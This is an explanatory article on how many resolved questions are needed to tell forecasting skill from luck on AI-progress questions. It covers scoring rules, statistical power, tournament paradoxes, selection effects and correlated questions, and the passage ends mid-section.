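# How Many Resolved Questions It Takes to Tell Skill from Luck in Forecasting AI Progress

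## Track records, scoring rules and statistical power

A forecaster's track record is the set of probabilities they gave on questions that have since resolved, and the scores those probabilities earned. A question resolves when the event happens or the deadline passes. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method for scoring these records, as Gneiting and Raftery note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Forecasting tournaments later applied it to geopolitics and economics, and in recent years to AI progress.

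Forecasting records on AI are of interest because advice about AI is hard to check. Suppose an adviser, human or machine, claims to understand where AI is going and tells a ministry what to do about it. The results may take years to appear, and the ministry will never see what would have followed from a different choice. But the adviser has also made forecasts about AI that resolve within months. Forty have resolved, with an average score of 0.18 on a scale where lower is better. A rival averaged 0.20 on the same 40 questions.

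The ministry wants to know whether the adviser is more skilled than the rival, or than a simple baseline such as the median forecast of a crowd, but the adviser's average score reflects both skill and chance. Even a good record would not show that the adviser's strategic advice is sound, because such advice consists largely of conditional forecasts (if one thing happens, how does the chance of another change?). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but puts conditional forecasts first among the open problems. Still, a record that cannot separate skill from luck on ordinary questions cannot help the ministry judge forecasts on the harder ones.

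### Questions and resolution

A forecasting question is about something that an observer can settle later. For a binary question, which has two possible outcomes, the forecaster states a probability for Yes. For a numeric question, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity, or at least a median. Resolving a question means settling it by criteria that its writer fixed in advance.

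Most of the work goes into those criteria. One binary example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates...*, a question about AI law with a deadline of 1 January 2026. For a Yes, a bill with binding requirements aimed specifically at AI had to pass both chambers and be signed or enacted over a veto. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not count. A numeric question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. Experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) all gave median answers between three and four hours.

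When a prediction is loosely worded, people can disagree about whether it came true. The yearly State of AI Report (2026) recorded a hit for its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. A Chinese model had come first on one leaderboard, for web development, but the report notes that it did not lead overall, so a sceptic could have recorded a miss.

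Questions about AI progress cover quite different subjects. The table gives four examples, three of them from a survey about 2025 whose results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Some questions are about new model releases. The betting site Manifold, which hosts *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, has run a market on whether Anthropic would release Claude 5 in 2026.

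| Kind | Question | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Company revenue | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Risk rating | Will OpenAI raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high? | 30% chance | Yes | Epoch AI |
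| Regulation | Will the US enact a federal law regulating AI before 2026? | 1% chance | No | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

That survey had only 11 questions, so a record of 40 is not small by the standards of the field. One of the 11, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, was dropped because OpenAI abolished the category during the year. Epoch AI later corrected the outcome of another, the result on a test of computer use called OSWorld, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

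### The Brier score and the log score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the most widely used score. For a binary question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for Yes and for No, which doubles the result, so some published scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 2. All Brier scores here use the 0 to 1 scale.

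The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. The log score extends easily to numeric questions. For these, the *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, describes taking the logarithm of the forecaster's probability density at the true value.

| Probability of Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
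|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. The worst possible Brier score on a single question is 1, while the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 log points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not, so one confident miss can dominate an average over 40 questions. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting only binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

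Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 0.7, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 0.95 to look decisive worsens it to 0.27, and saying 0.5 to be cautious worsens it to 0.25. In general, when the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest only when q equals p.

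Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Suppose a forecast's score were the probability it gave to the correct outcome, with higher being better. Metaculus calculates that an honest forecast of 17% for rolling a six on a fair die would earn 0.72 on average, while a false 5% would earn 0.80, so forecasters could raise their average scores by exaggerating their confidence.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the reward increases linearly with the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a winner-takes-all prize removes this incentive, because a contestant in second place can improve their chance of winning by making bolder forecasts than they believe. A ministry that hires whichever adviser tops a league table is offering such a prize.

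### What luck means

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) splits a tournament score into three parts. The first is the randomness in the events themselves, the p(1 − p) above, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The second is the forecaster's error, (q − p)². The third is chance variation, which averages out to zero in the long run but not over any particular 40 questions. The first two parts make up the expected score. A forecaster is more skilled than a rival if they have a better expected score on the same questions. They are lucky if they have a good average score but an expected score no better than that of the rival or the baseline.

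A forecaster can easily be lucky in this sense. On 40 unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 50%, a cautious forecaster who always says 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. An adviser who knows no more, but wants to seem to, says 0.6 or 0.4 at random. Each of the adviser's answers scores 0.16 if it leans the right way and 0.36 if it leans the wrong way, so the expected score is 0.26, slightly worse than the cautious forecaster's. But the adviser gets the better score if 23 or more of the 40 answers lean the right way, which happens about 21% of the time. Over 100 questions, Aldous puts the adviser's chance of coming out ahead at around 15%.

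The reason is that the score squares each error. Being wrong by 0.1 about a probability worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, while the outcome of a single question changes the adviser's score by 0.2. The ministry can't measure the errors directly because nobody observes the true probabilities. It has to use the score difference, which is one forecaster's score minus the other's on the same question, and test whether its average is larger than chance would readily produce.

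### Standard error, significance and power

Suppose someone runs such a test on a coin, tossing it 40 times to find out whether it is biased and counting each head as 1 and each tail as 0. The variance is the average squared distance of single results from their mean, which is 0.25 for a fair coin. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. The standard error is the standard deviation of the average of all the tosses, so it measures how much the observed share of heads typically differs from the true probability of heads. If the tosses are independent, it equals the standard deviation of a single toss divided by the square root of the number of tosses. For 40 tosses of a fair coin, that is about 0.08, or roughly three heads. A fair coin gives 17 to 23 heads in about 73% of such runs.

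The significance level is the false alarm rate that the tester agrees to accept before looking at the data, by convention 5%. For 40 tosses, that means declaring the coin biased only if it lands heads at least 27 times or at most 13 times. A fair coin does this just under 4% of the time. Moving each limit in by one head would raise the rate to 8%, above the 5% allowed. A P value is the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which is the first misreading in the long list in Greenland, Senn and colleagues' *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016).

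Now suppose the coin is biased, with a 60% chance of heads. It will average 24 heads in 40 tosses, fewer than the 27 needed to pass the test, and the test will detect the bias in only about 21% of runs. That figure is the test's statistical power, the probability, calculated before the data come in, that it detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 200 tosses for this coin. Even with 80% power, if two ministries each tested the same skilled adviser on separate sets of questions, there would be a 64% chance that both would find the skill and a 32% chance that they would disagree, according to Greenland and colleagues' arithmetic.

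With forecasters, the score difference on each question takes the place of the toss, and the hypothesis being tested is that the two forecasters have the same expected score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head score, which measures how much more accurate one side was on the questions both answered. The P value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always end up at least that far apart. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a statistically significant lead of 20 points. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference and also with differences too small for the test to detect, so the latest result doesn't show that the bots have drawn exactly level. The same applies when a ministry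 finds no significant gap between its adviser and the rival.

The coin example assumes that tosses are independent and have the same odds, but questions about AI progress meet neither condition. A year of fast scaling, in which developers train models with much more computing power, can raise mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in its survey tend to move together. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly every group had erred in the same direction. Forty such questions may therefore provide much less information than 40 tosses. The questions also differ in difficulty. If the crowd's 1% for a federal AI law before 2026 was right, a perfect forecaster could expect a Brier score of about 0.01 on that question. On Metaculus'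 *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which stood at 21% in mid-2026, the same forecaster would expect about 0.17 if the crowd was right again. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, attribute this part of a score to the forecasting environment rather than the forecaster, and Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only between scores on exactly the same set of situations. Taken alone, the adviser's 0.18 could be due entirely to easy questions, but the rival's 0.20 on the same list rules out that explanation, though it doesn't rule out luck.

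## The number of independent questions needed

Two quantities determine how many questions it takes to tell skill from luck: how much a forecaster's errors worsen the score on average, and how much chance makes the score vary. MacKay calls the first the penalty and the second the exposure. For a question with true probability p and forecast q, the penalty is (q − p)², and the exposure averages zero with variance (2q − 1)² × p(1 − p).

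His example is a forecaster who says 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5. On one question, the exposure has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the penalty of 0.01. Averaged over 100 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the same size as the penalty. The forecaster then still has a 16% chance of beating someone who always knows the true probability. Over 400 questions, that chance falls to 2%.

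Small errors are hard to detect because the penalty shrinks faster than the noise as the error gets smaller. A forecaster with an error of δ scores worse than a perfect forecaster by an average of δ² per question, while the standard deviation of the score difference is proportional to δ. Halving the error therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter but the noise only to a half, so detecting the difference takes four times as many questions.

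No real forecaster knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also compares two imperfect ones. If they forecast q and q′, their score difference on one question is (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X), where X is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Its variance is 4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)². Since 4p(1 − p) is at most 1, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts (the square root of the average squared gap). The ministry can calculate this bound from the forecasts alone, before any question resolves.

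An adviser's average score over 40 questions was 0.18, and a rival's was 0.20. If their forecasts typically differed by 0.1, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages is at most 0.016. At that limit, the gap of 0.02 is about 1.3 standard deviations, and two equally skilled forecasters would end up at least that far apart about 21% of the time. If their forecasts typically differed by 0.2, that rises to 53%. MacKay's rule of thumb treats a lead of more than 0.02 over 100 questions as convincing when forecasts differ by about 0.1. He concludes that he probably got lucky when he won his department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002.

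### The sample-size formula

To plan a comparison, the ministry needs to turn the calculation round and ask how many questions would reveal a real difference. Let d be the true average score difference and s the standard deviation of the difference on one question. Over N independent questions, the standard error is s/√N. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction, requires an observed average at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed average itself varies around d. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, d has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√N, which gives:

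N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² = 7.84 × s²/d²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for comparing two AI models on a set of test questions. In the paper's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

If one forecaster always gives the true probability p and another is always off by δ, their scores differ by δ² on average, and the variance of the difference is 4p(1 − p)δ². The formula then becomes N = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p)/δ².

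| Error (δ) | Average cost in Brier score | Questions needed if p = 0.5 | Questions needed if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 1,129 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 784 | 282 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 196 | 71 |

The p = 0.1 column has lower numbers because the outcomes vary less, but that doesn't make long shots good test questions. An error of 0.1 on a 10% event means forecasting 20% or 0%, which is a serious mistake. Someone who forecasts 4% for events with a 2% chance has doubled the true probability, but detecting that error would take about 1,540 questions.

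If the ministry cares only whether the adviser is better than the rival, it can relax the standard of proof by using a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and reduces the number of questions needed from 784 to about 620. With only 100 questions, the two-sided test has a power of about 17%.

A perfect forecaster is also unusually easy to distinguish, because a comparison between two imperfect forecasters includes the noise from both sets of errors. Suppose the adviser's typical error is 0.1 and the rival's is 0.17, so the adviser's expected Brier score is better by about 0.02. If their errors are unrelated, their forecasts typically differ by 0.2, and the test needs up to 784 questions. If they share many errors and their forecasts differ by only 0.1, it needs up to 196. Forty questions are therefore too few to establish the adviser's lead, even if it is real.

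Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, reach a similar figure for AI forecasters scored against market prices. They calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, and an advantage of 0.01 about four times as many. By the same rule, an advantage of 0.005 would take about 5,600.

All these figures assume independent questions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that in the extreme case where the first outcome determines all the others, the ministry learns nothing more by adding questions.

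### A check by simulation

Bosse studied the same problem by simulation in the Metaculus Journal. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome for each. He then made noisy forecasts by adding random errors to the log odds, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale, a given error moves a forecast of 50% by more percentage points than a forecast of 95%. He used a paired t-test to compare each noisy forecaster's log scores with those of a perfect forecaster. The test checks whether the average difference on shared questions is zero.

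The noisiest forecaster averaged 0.08 log points worse than the perfect one, but still won about 8% of 50-question contests. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose forecasts were 6.5 percentage points from the truth on average, won about 24%. Bosse found that even with a fairly large difference in skill, 100 questions produced a significant result less than half the time.

The formula agrees well with these results. With true probabilities spread evenly, noise with a standard deviation of n in the log odds lowers the expected score by about n²/12 log points per question, and the score difference per question has a variance of about n²/6. For the noisiest forecaster, n is 1, so over 50 questions the perfect forecaster's expected lead is about 1.4 standard errors, and the noisy one has an 8% chance of winning. With half the noise, the lead is 0.7 standard errors and the chance is 24%.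 By the formula, detecting the perfect forecaster's advantage with 80% power takes about 190 questions against the noisiest forecaster and 750 against the one with half the noise.

### Why both forecasters should answer the same questions

The formula uses the variance of the score difference, which is small only if both forecasters answered the same questions. Suppose half the questions have a true probability of 0.5 and half have 0.1, and one forecaster always gives the true probability while the other is always off by 0.1. The test needs about 530 questions if both forecasters answer the same ones, and about 6,050 per forecaster if each answers a separate set from the same mix.

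Comparing forecasters on the same questions reduces noise because most of the variation in a Brier score comes from the outcomes. When a 10% event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability scores badly. If both forecasters answered that question, the bad luck largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but if they answered separate questions, it stays in the comparison as noise. In the example, the two forecasters' scores on shared questions have a correlation of about 0.92, and pairing removes more than 90% of the variance. In Miller's example of AI models taking an ordinary test, the correlation is 0.5 and pairing removes a third. Pairing helps more with forecasters because they share the luck of the outcomes as well as the difficulty of the questions.

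Comparing forecasters on the same questions does not make up for a small sample. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models predict the results of training runs for other language models. On 147 shared questions about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, Claude Opus 5 beat an older, specialised statistical method by 0.03 on the paper's skill score. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.03 to 0.11, so Claude Opus 5 could be slightly worse than the statistical method or considerably better.

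### What a small record can show

Forty questions are still enough to detect a very bad forecaster. With p = 0.5, the formula gives 80% power at 40 questions for an error of about 0.44. An adviser who always says 5% or 95% about events that actually have a 50% chance would probably fail the test. Their expected Brier score is about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. The ministry could reasonably reject such an adviser after a few months.

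Picking the better of two forecasters is also easier than proving which is better. In Aldous's simulated contests of 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 0.1 beats one with a typical error of 0.2 about 92% of the time, and one with a typical error of 0.15 about 78% of the time. If the ministry has to hire one of two candidates and has no other information, it should take the one with the better score, even when the difference isn't statistically significant. Treating that choice as evidence of skill is risky, and the risk grows with the number of candidates.

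### Choosing the best of many

Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, upwards or downwards at random. These amounts were spread evenly from 0 for the most accurate contestant to 0.3 for the least accurate. The most likely winners were around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

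In a large forecasting tournament, a less accurate forecaster can beat the best ones, which Aldous calls the prediction tournament paradox. The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones have worse expected scores, but their errors go in different directions, and with many of them, some will by luck have erred towards the outcomes that occurred. If every true probability is 0.5, a perfect forecaster's total over 100 questions is exactly 25, where lower is better. A contestant who is off by 0.2 expects 29, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With hundreds of such contestants, Aldous expects the winning total to be around 23.

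*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a single event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't.

The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised the smallest error from 0 to 0.1 or 0.15, better forecasters again won more often than worse ones, though less reliably than one might expect. His model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them land near the truth by luck. A later paper, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), describes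 the model's assumptions as hard to verify. The simulation therefore shows that a win can be weak evidence of skill, but the ministry can't use it to determine how weak that evidence is in any particular tournament.

Very short contests can favour bad forecasting even more strongly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated 10,000 contests of ten binary questions. Ten honest, skilled contestants had small errors, and ten unskilled ones had errors up to four times as large. Five more had small errors but gambled by randomly changing their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. Another group exaggerated all its forecasts. The gamblers were the most likely to reach the top five, followed by the unskilled contestants, then the exaggerators, and finally the honest, skilled contestants.

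Even with 30 numeric questions, distorting forecasts could improve the chance of a high finish. In a simulated field of 100, a contestant who knew the exact distribution behind every question finished in the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for contestants who shifted their forecasts slightly away from it. Sempere and Lawsen recommend awarding prizes over much larger sets of questions. They also note that forecasters could earn the title of superforecaster by finishing in the top 2% on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with just over 100 predictions.

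Frongillo and colleagues prove that if forecasters answer honestly, the number of independent events needed to find a forecaster close to the best grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The numbers are still very high because the guarantee covers the worst case. To be 95% sure of choosing someone within 0.02 of the best expected Brier score, the guarantee requires about 18,000 events for two candidates and about 38,000 for 100.

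### The winner's inflated score

Even when the ministry chooses well, the winner's score will usually overstate their skill, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. If three candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the top scorer will look better than they really are by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 candidates, the figure is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

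The inflation is smaller when the candidates' true values differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the noise, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average and is the best option 73% of the time. If the spacing is three standard deviations, it is overrated by 0.07 on average and is the best option 98% of the time. An error in the original simulation had understated the inflation, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case.

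For the ministry, the effect is large. Suppose it has 30 candidates who are all as good as the crowd median, and each typically differs from the crowd by 0.1 on a question, independently of the others. Over 40 questions, the best of them will appear to beat the crowd by about 0.03. The chance that at least one appears to beat it by at least 0.02 is about 96%.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

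If the ministry tests each of those 30 candidates against the crowd at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each candidate needs a P value below 0.17%, or a difference of 3.14 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It also raises the number of questions needed for an error of 0.1 from 784 to about 1,590 with 30 candidates and about 2,120 with 300.

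Bonferroni suits a ministry that wants to hire one adviser and avoid any mistake. If the ministry wants a shortlist and can tolerate a few candidates who were only lucky, it can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the candidates it accepts. The usual method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the P values from smallest to largest. With 30 candidates and a 5% rate, the limit is 0.17% for the smallest P value, 0.33% for the next, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The ministry finds the largest P value that is within its limit, and accepts that candidate and everyone ranked before them. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version also works when the tests depend on each other.

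*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) applies both methods to 1,101 accounts on the betting site Polymarket that looked skilled. One criterion was being right on at least 65% of 20 or more events in the previous 180 days. Someone guessing at random on 20 even-odds events would achieve that about 13% of the time, and the site has more than 1.5 million accounts, so Jia and Sun treat their criteria as a first screen, not as proof of skill. In their simulations, 0.4% to 0.6% of the accounts accepted under the stricter correction were false discoveries, but this rose to between 12.5% and 39.4% when the test ignored links between events.

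### Shrinking a score towards a prior

To estimate how good the winner probably is, which a significance test does not do, the ministry can combine the winner's record with a prior, a distribution describing how much skill it expected candidates to have before seeing their scores. This moves extreme scores towards the average, with the largest adjustments for the shortest records.

If the prior and the noise are both normally distributed, the estimated lead equals the prior mean plus a weight times the difference between the observed lead and the prior mean. The weight is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error. Suppose candidates' true leads over the crowd have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and each candidate's forecasts typically differ from the crowd's by 0.1.

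| Questions | Observed lead | Standard error | Weight on the record | Estimated true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.022 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.016 |

A lead of 0.02 over 40 questions shrinks to about 0.006, with a 75% chance that the candidate is truly better than the crowd. The same lead over 400 questions shrinks only to 0.016, and the chance rises to over 99.9%. Shrinkage can also change the ranking. In the table, the candidate with 20 questions has the largest observed lead but the smallest lead after shrinkage.

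If the prior is right, a shrunken estimate needs no further adjustment for the number of candidates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the experiments that passed a selection threshold, the raw estimates were too high on average, but the shrunken estimates were not, wherever the threshold was set. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after selection.

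The ministry's estimates are sensitive to its prior, especially when there are few questions. Perhaps few individuals are better than a crowd, so a prior average of −0.01 could be more realistic than zero. That change lowers the estimate for the candidate who led by 0.02 over 40 questions from 0.006 to −0.001, and the chance that they are truly better than the crowd from 75% to 43%. With 400 questions, it lowers the estimate only from 0.016 to 0.014. A ministry that doesn't trust its prior can instead choose a candidate on one set of questions and measure their skill on a new set, because the measured skill is inflated only when the same results are used for both.

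## Why questions with a shared driver count for fewer

The sample sizes above assume independent questions, but many questions about AI progress have a shared driver, a common cause such as the pace of scaling that moves their outcomes in the same direction. A forecaster who guesses that pace correctly can then seem to have been right 40 separate times, although most of those successes come from one guess.

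### The design effect and the effective sample size

Take n results, such as the score differences between two advisers on n questions. Suppose that each result has variance s² and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

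With independent questions, ρ is zero and the variance is s²/n, as in the earlier sample-size formula. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision:

Effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

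In the second form, adding questions shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/n, so the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n grows but never exceeds it.

| Correlation (ρ) | 40 questions are worth | 400 questions are worth | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.8 | 80.2 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.36 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Even a small correlation matters when the group is large. Fisher (1925) gives an example from botany, with counts of failed ovules in 100 seed pods from each of 60 trees. Counts from the same tree had a correlation of only 0.068, but the design effect is 7.8, so the 6,000 pods give an overall average about as precise as 770 independent pods would.

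Fisher called this quantity the intraclass correlation. He treated each result as the sum of a part common to the whole group and a part of its own. The intraclass correlation is the common part's share of the total variance. Averaging over more members of the group makes their individual parts cancel out but leaves the common part unchanged, which is why there is a limit. For AI forecasts, the group is the questions in one period, a stretch of time in which all questions share one realisation of the driver. The examples below use a period of one year.

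### A fast year and a slow year

Suppose AI progress in a given year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and nobody can tell in advance which. The ministry asks 40 questions about whether benchmark scores will pass certain thresholds. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow year. Given the pace, the questions resolve independently of each other.

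Adviser A says 70% on every question and adviser B says 50%. Before the year begins, the probability of Yes is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, so B is exactly right and A is off by 0.2 on every question.

| | Chance of Yes | A's expected Brier score | B's Brier score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast year | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Slow year | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Before the year begins | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

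The pace moves the chance of Yes 0.3 above or below its average, which contributes a variance of 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance of a Yes-or-No outcome with probability 0.5 is 0.25, so by Fisher's definition the correlation is ρ = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The score differences between A and B have the same correlation, because A's lead on a question depends only on whether the question resolves Yes. With 40 questions, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.36 = 15.04, and the effective sample size is 40/15.04, or about 2.7. However many questions about the same year are added, the effective sample size stays below 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

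Now suppose AI progress turns out to be fast that year and 32 of the 40 questions resolve Yes. A wins by an average of 0.08 per question. An analyst who treats the questions as independent would divide the standard deviation of the 40 score differences, 0.16, by √40 to get a standard error of about 0.025. The t statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error, is about 3.2, well above the usual threshold of about 2. The P value is well below 1%, so the analyst concludes that A is more skilled.

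A's lead is statistically significant on such a test whenever at least 30 questions resolve Yes, which happens in about 84% of fast years. Over fast and slow years together, A, the worse adviser, therefore appears significantly better about 42% of the time. If the two advisers were equally good and the questions were independent, A would appear significantly better only about 2.5% of the time.

The test fails because the spread of results within one year doesn't reflect the uncertainty about whether the year would be fast or slow. A fast year raises A's expected lead on all 40 questions by the same amount, so the differences between questions stay small. If we include the chance that the year could have been slow, the standard error of the average lead is about 0.12, which is larger than A's lead of 0.08.

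Perhaps A deserves some credit for expecting a fast year. A's forecast of 70% on every question implies a five-in-six chance of a fast year, since 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. B's forecasts imply a one-in-two chance. If the ministry initially found the two views equally plausible, a fast year should raise its confidence in A's view from 50% to 62.5%. An analyst who wrongly treated the 40 questions as independent and multiplied their probabilities would find the results about 800 times as likely under A's forecasts as under B's, and would become 99.9% confident in A.

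### More questions or more years

The ministry would need 196 independent questions to detect an error of 0.2 with 80% power, according to the earlier formula. Because its questions share a driver, it has to multiply that number by the design effect of 15.04, which gives about 2,950 questions. At 40 questions a year, that would take about 74 years, assuming each year's pace is independent of the last.

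A shorter record can easily favour A, the wrong adviser. After ten years and 400 questions, A would still be ahead about 16% of the time. If the 400 questions were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 40,000.

Asking more questions each year hardly helps. With 10 a year, the ministry would need about 83 years, and with 400 a year it would still need about 71. Medical researchers know this limit from cluster-randomised trials, in which they assign whole villages, hospitals or teams to a treatment instead of individual patients. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick check of whether such a trial is possible. The number of groups in each arm has to exceed ρ times the number of individuals an ordinary trial would need in that arm. The same rule gives the ministry a minimum of 196 × 0.36, or about 71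 years.

Hemming and colleagues apply the check to a trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. An ordinary trial would need 385 women per arm to detect a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. If ρ is 0.005, the check requires only two teams per arm, so the trial's 20 are enough, with 22 women in each team. If ρ is 0.07, it requires 27 teams per arm, so 20 are too few no matter how many women each team includes. The smallest rise the trial could then reliably detect is 12 percentage points.

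Planners therefore need a good estimate of ρ, which they rarely have. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005) consider a trial with 15 groups per arm and a modest treatment effect in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*. To reach 80% power, the trial needs 25 patients per group if ρ is 0.02 and 98 if ρ is 0.05. If ρ is 0.10, no number of patients per group is enough. They also cite a trial whose estimate of ρ was 0.012 at the interim analysis and 0.031 at the end. A ministry with two or three years of AI forecasts has even less data for estimating ρ, because it has seen the shared driver take only two or three values.

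### The correlation that matters is between score differences

Correlated outcomes weaken a comparison between two forecasters only if the differences between their scores are also correlated. Jarman and Smith make a related point about forecasts of physical systems. In some of their examples, the quantity being forecast is correlated over time but the scores are not. In another, the scores are correlated although the quantity shows no linear correlation.

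The difference between two advisers' scores on a question is (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X), where q and q′ are their forecasts and X is the outcome. The outcome affects the difference only through the term −2(q′ − q)X, so whom it helps depends on whose forecast is higher. If adviser A is above adviser B on two questions, a fast year helps A on both, but if A is above B on the first and below on the second, a fast year helps A on the first and hurts A on the second.

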